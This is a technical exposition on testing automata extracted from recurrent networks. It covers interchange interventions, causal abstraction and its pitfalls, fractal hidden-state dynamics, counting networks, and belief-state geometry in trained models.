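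4. Now take v from a different cell. The automaton predicts the output from v's state after reading w. Count how often the network's output matches, with a separate count for continuations on which the automaton predicts a change.

The separate count matters because two states may give the same answer for most continuations. In the automaton for strings without 000, states A and B give different answers for only one of the eight three-symbol continuations, 001. A swap that had no effect would therefore still score seven out of eight.

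A small parity network shows how the test works. Its hidden state has two components:

p' = p if x = 0, and −p if x = 1

r' = 0.5r + 0.5x

It starts at p = 1 and r = 0, and accepts if p is above zero, which happens when the number of 1s is even. The output does not depend on r, which is the record of recent symbols from the fractal prediction machine.

Suppose the analyst divides the state space at p = 0. The strings 00 and 11 lead to the hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 0.75), which are in the same cell, and swapping them changes no later output. The string 1 leads to (−1, 0.5), which is in the other cell. Replacing the hidden state for 11 with this one reverses every later answer, as the two-state automaton predicts.

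If the cut is at r = 0.5 instead, one cell holds the strings that end in 1 and the other holds the rest. Grid extraction then gives a two-state machine that accepts every string except those ending in 1, and this machine is wrong about half the time. The strings 1 and 11 now share a cell, and the same swap still reverses every answer. This time the reversal counts as a failure, because the cell mixes two states.

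In the mixed cell, two strings agree on every continuation if they have the same parity and on none if they don't. Averaging over all pairs gives about 50 per cent agreement and hides this split, so it is better to report agreement pair by pair. Rare mixtures also take many pairs to find. If one string in a hundred belongs to the wrong state, only about 2 per cent of random pairs are mixed, and the analyst needs about 150 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of including one.

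Grid extraction lets the first hidden state in a cell stand for the whole cell. This swaps that state for the others without checking that the cell would pass this test. In the example, (−1, 0.5) stood for (1, 0.75). *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* notes that clustering methods commonly keep only the most frequent transition. This hides the pairs of hidden states that would have failed the test.

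*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports a one-step version of the test. The researchers trained networks with noise in their recurrent units, then started a network from different points in a cluster and fed it one symbol. The network moved to the same next cluster from all of them. For one Tomita language they found eight such clusters, which minimization reduced to five states.

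### Swapping part of the hidden state

A recurrent network has no memory besides its hidden state, so the whole-state test produces the same output as running the string vw from the start. A failed swap within a cell shows that the cell is bad, but a successful one shows only that the network treats the two strings alike. A network that stores every training string separately also passes, as long as it answers vw correctly.

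Exchanging only part of the hidden state can show which part determines the output. In the parity network, if we take p from the string 00 and keep r from the string 1, we get the state (1, 0.5). No string produces this state, because r equals 0.5 only after a string whose single 1 comes last. From this artificial state, the network behaves as if the number of 1s so far were even. Exchanging r alone changes no output. So p serves as the automaton's state, and r is a trace that never affects the output.

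That experiment was easy because p and r each have their own unit. In a trained network, a feature usually spans many units, and the analyst has to find it before swapping it.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

In research on interpreting neural networks, Geiger and colleagues define an interchange intervention as fixing some variables of a system at the values they would take on a different input. In the network, this means replacing part of its activations, and in the automaton, replacing its current state. The automaton is a causal abstraction of the network if some translation between the two makes the outcomes match for every such pair of interventions. When the match is imperfect, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how close the approximation is by the share of swaps with matching outcomes, called interchange intervention accuracy.

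To swap a feature that spans many units, the analyst first changes coordinates:

h_new = Q⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source ]

The matrix Q rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of 0s and 1s that selects the coordinates to copy from the source. In the parity network, Q can be the identity, and D selects p. For trained networks, a method called distributed alignment search adjusts Q by gradient descent until the swaps produce the outputs that the automaton or program predicts.

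Geiger and colleagues studied a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm first compares the objects within each pair. No group of neurons matched these intermediate steps, and the researchers found them only after rotating a hidden layer.

### Number variables in recurrent networks

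Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this method to recurrent networks. The networks read 1 to 20 demonstration symbols and a trigger symbol, then had to produce as many response symbols as there were demonstration symbols, and then stop. Training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17. The researchers trained LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler gated network), mostly with 128 units and five random starts per condition, to more than 99 per cent accuracy.

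They then tested two programs that both solve the task. One keeps a single count that goes up during the demonstration and down during the response, and also records the current phase. The other keeps two counts that only go up, one per phase, and stops when they are equal. With quantities up to 20, the two-count program has about 250 states when written as an automaton. Only the difference between the counts affects later outputs, so minimization reduces these to the 42 states of the single-count program.

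The researchers learned each alignment from 10,000 sample swaps and tested it on other swaps. A swap counted as correct only if the network then produced every remaining symbol the program predicted. The table gives the percentage of correct swaps for the single count and for the demonstration count of the two-count program. It compares rotations with general invertible linear maps, which can also stretch and skew the coordinates.

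| Network | Response symbol | Single count, rotation | Single count, linear | Demonstration count, rotation | Demonstration count, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | separate | 95 | 99 | 48 | 92 |
| LSTM | separate | 99 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| GRU | same as demonstration | 37 | 99 | 25 | 97 |
| LSTM | same as demonstration | 96 | 99 | 86 | 98 |

With a separate response symbol and a rotation, the swaps show clearly that the networks use a single count, although the two-count program gives the same outputs. Accuracy on these swaps rose and levelled off at about the same time as accuracy on the task. If the networks had memorized first and developed the count later, as van Rossem and Saxe's parity network did with its two states, accuracy on the swaps would have lagged behind accuracy on the task.

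The third row, where one symbol served for both phases, is harder to interpret. Neither program fitted the GRUs under a rotation, and a plot of one such GRU's hidden states showed why. The states moved along a line during the demonstration, then jumped to the start of a parallel line and moved in the same direction again, at a speed that depended on the quantity. Both programs nevertheless fitted almost perfectly under a linear map, and Grant and colleagues did not conclude that these GRUs have a separate count and phase.

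Linear maps don't fit every program, though. A third program, which Grant and colleagues modelled on the plot, reached at most 89 per cent with a linear map. The two-count program could not have scored as high as it did if the hidden state kept only the difference between the counts, so the networks must retain traces of both.

Even the well-aligned counts were graded. Swap accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got larger and as the source and target counts got further apart. If the counts were fully discrete states, we would expect errors not to depend on the numbers. Part of the effect may come from the data, since a network that counts to 20 passes through the small numbers every time, and small numbers also dominated the swaps used to learn the rotation. Still, an analyst who extracts a 42-state automaton from such a network should expect neighbouring large counts to be the first states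 to get mixed up.

Two further results show why the swap is useful. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units closely tracked the count, but swapping their activity transferred the count in only 40 per cent of trials. Grant and colleagues also replaced whole hidden states in two-layer transformers. Unlike in a recurrent network, this left the output unchanged in 96 per cent of trials, because these transformers recompute the count from the earlier symbols at each step. Their hidden states can also be sorted into cells, but the model does not carry those cells forward as states.

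### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

In these experiments the analyst no longer chooses the cells directly, but does choose which maps the search may use. Kolen's worry about the observer therefore returns in a new form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from runs on other inputs, as the swaps here do, and it makes five assumptions:

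- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different hidden states.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A simplified version of the parity network shows how such a map can work. It keeps only the record r, reads strings limited to ten symbols, and has an output map that adds up the binary digits of r to decide between odd and even. Its recurrent map only stores symbols and never tracks parity. But an analyst can describe each value of r by the parity of its digits and all the digits except the newest. Together these determine the newest digit, so the description loses nothing. Replacing the parity with that of another string flips the newest digit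 whenever the two parities differ, and from then on the network answers as if it had read the other string. The two-state automaton therefore gets a perfect score on the swap test, even though the analyst's map and the output layer calculate the parity.

For recurrent networks, the second assumption is the most important, because merging breaks it. An algorithm could track the parity of 1s at odd and even positions separately, then combine the two parities. Swapping one of them should change the answer in a way that depends on that parity alone. In the network that keeps only p, the hidden value of 1 or −1 contains only the combination, so no map can do better than chance. The network that keeps the record r could pass with a suitable map. Mergers like those in van Rossem and Saxe's network are therefore strong evidence, because they limit what any map can recover. Tiny leftover differences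 might still let an extreme map recover the past, which is another reason to check that the states survive noise.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such maps. On the task of comparing relations between pairs, a flexible non-linear map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy with a randomly initialized network. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn this only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

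The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it works on inputs outside the data used to find it. The learned map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. An analyst who tests only on strings like those used to fit the map would miss this kind of failure.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several incompatible explanations can also get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a feedforward network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, the odd-or-even task for two symbols. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations built from logic gates.

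The researchers first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85, each of which could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where swaps gave perfect accuracy. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments with hidden layers of two to five neurons, fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such match. The median number of matches rose from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

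Extracting an automaton removes some of this ambiguity, because two analysts who recover the minimal DFA from the same network can't disagree about its states. They can still disagree about where in the network those states are, and about whether a state breaks down into parts such as a count and a phase. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise notes that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

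Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simple explanations would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation just because it has one more node. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That is enough for an analyst who only wants to predict outputs, but it does not show whether the states belong to the network.

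### Restricting the map, and its limits

Allowing only simple maps does not always solve this problem, because linear maps can fit two different programs equally well, as in Grant and colleagues' GRUs. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores its features linearly, but otherwise see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

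Sutter, Yao and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even simple maps can produce false positives. Their thought experiment adds one neuron to a language model that chooses between singular and plural verbs. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the rest of the model doesn't use it. Changing the subject's gender changes the neuron by 2. Swapping activity along a direction halfway between the neuron and the direction that controls the verb turns this into a change of 1 in each. With enough amplification, gender appears to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. They proved that an invertible linear map can always produce this effect if one direction separates the inputs well enough and another steers the output, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

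They found a practical case in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Earlier researchers had proposed that it computes whether to carry a one, but rotations had failed to locate this variable. A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates made the swaps work. Removing those two coordinates from the hidden state lowered accuracy only to 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent after removing two random coordinates, so the model barely relied on them. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence against the carry variable but not proof.

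Removal is also a useful extra check for an automaton. In the full parity network, setting p to zero leaves the network unable to answer, while setting r to zero has no effect. Another check is to move the hidden state to many points across the swapped coordinates and record the output at each. In a sound alignment, the hidden states from ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that produce their outputs, whereas in the false alignments those states separate along one direction and the output changes along another.

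Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach which maps to allow. For an automaton, this means fitting any map on short strings and testing it on much longer ones. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network is a good control. Another is to test an automaton known to be wrong, as Grant and colleagues did with their third program.

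An analyst can also avoid fitting a map. Whole-state swaps don't need one, because extraction has already fixed the cells. For a partial swap, the analyst can average the hidden states of the strings in each of two automaton states, then swap only along the line between the two averages. In the parity network, odd and even strings of any fixed length above one have the same average r, so this line runs exactly along p. The method misses nonlinear features, so failure is weak evidence against the automaton. But if the swap succeeds on long strings that weren't used to compute the averages, the analyst can't have obtained the result by searching for a map that produces it.

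## When no finite set of states fits the network

Sometimes the extracted automaton changes with every grid, and finer cells only add states, as they did for network N2. The extraction method may be at fault. Another explanation, which Kolen offered in *Recurrent Networks: State Machines or Iterated Function Systems?*, is that some networks have no finite set of states, and the geometry of their dynamics describes them better than an automaton can.

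### One map for each symbol

A recurrent network that reads symbols is an iterated function system, which is a set of maps on the same space that can be applied in any order. Each symbol has its own map on the hidden state, and the input string determines the order. If all the maps are contractions, the hidden states settle onto a set made up of smaller copies of itself, one for each symbol. When the copies don't touch, this set is a fractal.

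A network with one unit is enough to show this. It starts at h = 0 and reads symbols x that are 0 or 1:

h' = (h + 2x)/3

A 0 puts h in the lowest third of the interval from 0 to 1, and a 1 puts it in the highest third, so the middle third stays empty. Within each of those two thirds, the previous symbol makes the same division on a smaller scale. After k symbols, h lies in one of 2^k pieces, each 3^(−k) wide. In the limit these pieces form the Cantor set.

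As with the fractal prediction machine, an analyst who uses the pieces as cells gets a machine that remembers the last k symbols. The set has gaps at every scale, so its shape doesn't single out a value of k, and any finite partition depends on the resolution the analyst chooses.

The network's output may still determine how to divide the state space. Suppose the network accepts when h is above 1/4. Reading a 0 puts h above 1/4 only if h was above 3/4, so splitting cells by what the network does next adds a cut at 3/4. Reading a 1 puts h above 3/4 only if h was above 1/4, where there is already a cut. The refinement therefore ends with three states, even though the reachable hidden states form a fractal.

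In base 3, 1/4 is 0.020202…, and each round of refinement removes the leading digit. Because the digits repeat, refinement eventually stops producing new cuts. If the threshold's digits are instead 0s and 2s that never settle into a repeating pattern, every round adds a cut and a state, so the language is not regular. Each symbol still brings hidden states three times closer together, so the Lyapunov exponent is negative and the network is not chaotic. But with infinitely many cuts in one interval, some must be arbitrarily close together, so noise of any fixed size would mix up some of the states between them.

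### A network that counts

Wiles and colleagues describe networks that learned to count. One had two recurrent units and predicted the next symbol in a sequence of strings aⁿbⁿ, each a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. It couldn't predict when the first b would come, but it could predict the remaining b's and the a that starts the next string.

On a run of a's, the hidden state converges to the point (0.44, 0.03). Near that point, each a multiplies the remaining distance by about 0.775 and moves the state to the opposite side of the point. The first b takes the state close to another point, (0.05, 0.41), which repels it, and each further b multiplies its distance from that point by about 1.36. Since 0.775 × 1.36 is about 1.05, each b roughly cancels the contraction from one a. The last b carries the state across the boundary at which the network starts to predict an a.

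The hidden states for higher counts lie closer together, but the network must still respond differently to later input from each one. If a cell around the fixed point they approach is a tenth as wide as the state's initial distance from that point, the cell merges all counts above about nine. Making the cell ten times narrower distinguishes only about nine more counts.

After training on n from 1 to 11, many of these networks also handled n = 12 and 13, and one reached 18. One network trained with an evolutionary method went from handling n = 42 to handling n = 49 without having been given the lengths in between. A DFA built for the training strings would have no states for longer ones. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned a non-regular language. They accept that noise prevents such networks from counting reliably without limit, and compare this to people who know a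 grammar but make mistakes on deeply nested sentences.

### States defined by the future they predict

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young developed a definition of state that doesn't require cells. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible continuation has the same probability after both. This is the Nerode relation with probabilities in place of accept and reject. Once the observer has chosen which symbols to record, the process alone determines its causal states. The observer can still change them by recording different symbols, as Kolen and Pollack did when they divided the wheel into three regions instead of two.

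Renaming the symbols leaves causal states unchanged, but it can change other descriptions of a network. In *Invariants for Neural Automata*, Uria-Albizuri, Carmantini and colleagues (2023) studied networks built to run symbolic programs, in which the designer assigns a number to each symbol. Reassigning the numbers changed the network's average activation, although the program was the same. Measurements stayed the same only if they depended on which symbols in a string equal one another, and not on the numbers assigned to them.

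Even a very simple process may have infinitely many causal states. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, give the example of an alarm with two hidden regimes. At each step, the alarm sounds with probability 1/10 in the quiet regime and 9/10 in the busy regime, and the regime changes with probability 1/5. This is a hidden Markov model, a random process whose hidden states affect the symbols an observer sees.

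An observer who hears only the alarm can keep a belief p, the probability that the next step falls in the busy regime. Bayes' rule gives one update for each observation:

after an alarm: p' = 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p)

after silence: p' = 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.1p / (0.9 − 0.8p)

The fraction is the revised belief about the step just observed, and the rest allows for a change of regime. Starting from p = 0.5, a run of alarms gives these values:

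| Alarms in a row | Belief p | Chance of another alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.7400 | 0.6920 |
| 2 | 0.7775 | 0.7220 |
| 3 | 0.7815 | 0.7252 |
| 4 | 0.7819 | 0.7255 |

The belief approaches 0.7820 but never reaches it, so every additional alarm produces a new value. Each value of p gives a different chance of an alarm on the next step, so each is a separate causal state.

No two histories lead to the same belief. The two updates form an iterated function system whose ranges do not overlap. An alarm always leaves p between 0.629 and 0.782, and silence leaves it between 0.218 and 0.371, so p determines the last observation. Reversing that update gives the previous belief, which determines the observation before it, and so on back to the start. An exact deterministic observer therefore needs infinitely many states, even though two hidden states are enough to produce the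 alarm sequence.

### Belief states in trained networks

If training pushes networks towards optimal prediction, their hidden states should carry such beliefs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. In the version that later studies describe, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each state has its own most likely symbol, which it emits 85 per cent of the time. A belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal.

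They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal, even on the 80 per cent of the data they had left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not something linear regression can find in any large set of activations.

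A second process, RRXOR, has only 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The linear map recovered beliefs from the activations, and the distances between them closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched the differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later symbols. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformer uses these beliefs.

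In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai extended the result to recurrent networks. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers, each with four layers of 64 units, and found the expected geometry in all of them. For the LSTMs and transformers, similarities between recovered beliefs matched those between true beliefs with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00.

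The main controls were untrained networks and beliefs from models that remember only the last three symbols. The untrained control matters because a random network that contracts also has a fractal set of hidden states. The linear fit from the untrained networks' hidden states to the correct beliefs was poor. For the three-symbol beliefs, R² ranged from 0.5 to 0.88 on Mess3 and from 0.36 to 0.56 on two processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate.

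One of those two, the Bloch Walk, has four symbols. Its belief is a point in a disc, and when the point is at the centre, each symbol moves it in one of four perpendicular directions. The point changes as the state of a quantum bit would, but an ordinary computer can calculate the change with two real numbers. The trained networks represented this disc.

These networks read strings of at most eight symbols. Mess3 has 9,840 such strings, so a finite tree with one state per string would also reproduce every belief in the test. The experiments show that the geometry of beliefs organizes the hidden states for these strings, but they don't show that it does so for longer ones.

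A good linear fit can also find directions in the hidden state that the network doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, returned to the Mess3 transformer and changed its activations along the directions that ordinary regression had found. The output hardly moved. Regression gives each independent direction a weight of

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

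where n is the number of samples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. A direction that barely varies can then get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance, and a single such direction held 91.5 per cent of the total squared weight.

With λ = 0.1, the fit to the beliefs had about 40 times the squared error, and the recovered triangle was visibly distorted. But changes along the new directions moved the output almost as the theory predicts, and the error in that prediction was about 110 times smaller than before. Emneby and colleagues chose λ to minimize this prediction error, but a separate search that never used the beliefs for decoding found similar directions. On Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the transformer uses the belief or those probabilities.

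In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated beliefs about a process's hidden state from next-symbol probabilities. They gave six open language models, without further training, prompts of 20,000 symbols generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps from the language models' activations recovered the beliefs with peak R² from 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, this was more accurate than the correct next-symbol probabilities alone would allow. Replacing one belief with another in the activations moved the models' predictions towards those of the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. The paper leaves open whether the information beyond next-symbol probabilities affects predictions of later symbols.

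The models' behaviour was simpler than this geometry suggests. Qwen3.5-9B, the model studied most closely, typically predicted about as accurately as a model that remembers the last three to five symbols. For a process with two symbols, remembering five takes only 32 states. Good predictions on such a process are therefore weak evidence that a network needs infinitely many states.

The fit was weaker in more realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports an R² of 0.49 at the best layer for a hidden variable with eight values. The linear map identified the current value 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an optimal observer.

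Recurrent networks can also imitate a few hidden states without settling into any of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studied networks with 150 units that reproduce the outputs of hidden Markov models with two to five states. It found that without input, the network's hidden state comes to rest at a single point. With random input, it moves around an orbit, and different parts of the orbit make different outputs more likely.

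### What to report instead of an exact automaton

When no finite machine is exact for all strings, an analyst can still report one that is exact up to a stated length. To accept the strings aⁿbⁿ for n from 0 to N and reject everything else, a DFA needs 2N + 2 states: N + 1 to count the a's, N to count down the b's, and one for strings that no continuation can make acceptable. This gives 22 states for N = 10 and 100 for N = 49. An exact observer of the alarm needs a state for every history, which means 2,047 states for histories of up to ten steps and about 2.1 million for up to twenty.

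It is therefore worth extracting machines for several lengths and reporting how the number of states grows. Steady growth suggests a counter. Doubling with each symbol suggests that the machine keeps the whole history, though the number of states in a large finite automaton can also double at first.

Allowing a small error can greatly reduce the number of states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that histories with nearby beliefs make similar predictions, so merging them does limited harm. Feng and Meng calculated how much for the alarm. They measure the distance between beliefs as the difference in ln(p/(1 − p)), and each observation reduces this distance to at most 0.6 of its previous size. If the observer rounds its belief by at most 0.04 after every step, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.04/(1 − 0.6) = 0.1. This rounding takes 29 states and keeps the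 probability the observer gives to any future event within about 10 per cent of the correct one, however long the observer runs.

A machine that has to generate the sequence itself needs more states. It uses its approximate belief to choose each symbol and then updates that belief, so small errors in the symbol probabilities add up along the string. The table gives the number of states in Feng and Meng's constructions at a tolerance of 0.1. The average error is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the whole continuation's true probability to the probability the machine assigns it.

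| Task | Length covered | States used | States needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict any future event | unlimited | 29 | 6 |
| Generate, error limited on every string | 100 | 257 | 6 |
| Generate, error limited on every string | 10,000 | 3,139 | 11 |
| Generate, average error limited | 100 | 51 | 4 |
| Generate, average error limited | 10,000 | 183 | 11 |

The growth in the table comes from requiring that the symbols determine the machine's next state. A probabilistic machine can use the 29-state observer while it reads symbols, then pick one of the two regimes at random, using the probabilities given by the observer's current state. It follows the original process from there and needs 31 states in total for any length. Extraction can produce probabilistic machines too, since the method Jacobsson and colleagues used estimates transition probabilities before it has finished splitting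 cells. A report of such a machine should give its error on new strings and the lengths of those strings. If the machine is nondeterministic but has no probabilities, the report should identify which strings the machine definitely accepts or rejects and which it leaves undecided.

Even a probabilistic machine with finitely many states can only approximate a process like the Bloch Walk. A continuous description then gives the variables the network tracks, the map each symbol applies to them, and the rule that turns them into outputs. For the counting network, these are the positions of two fixed points, the factors 0.775 and 1.36, and the output boundary.

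An analyst can test such a description on strings that a length-limited DFA doesn't cover. If noise shifts the counting network's state by a thousandth of its initial distance from the attracting point, the factor 0.775 implies that different counts become hard to tell apart around n = 27. The analyst can add that much noise and see whether the network starts to miscount near that value.
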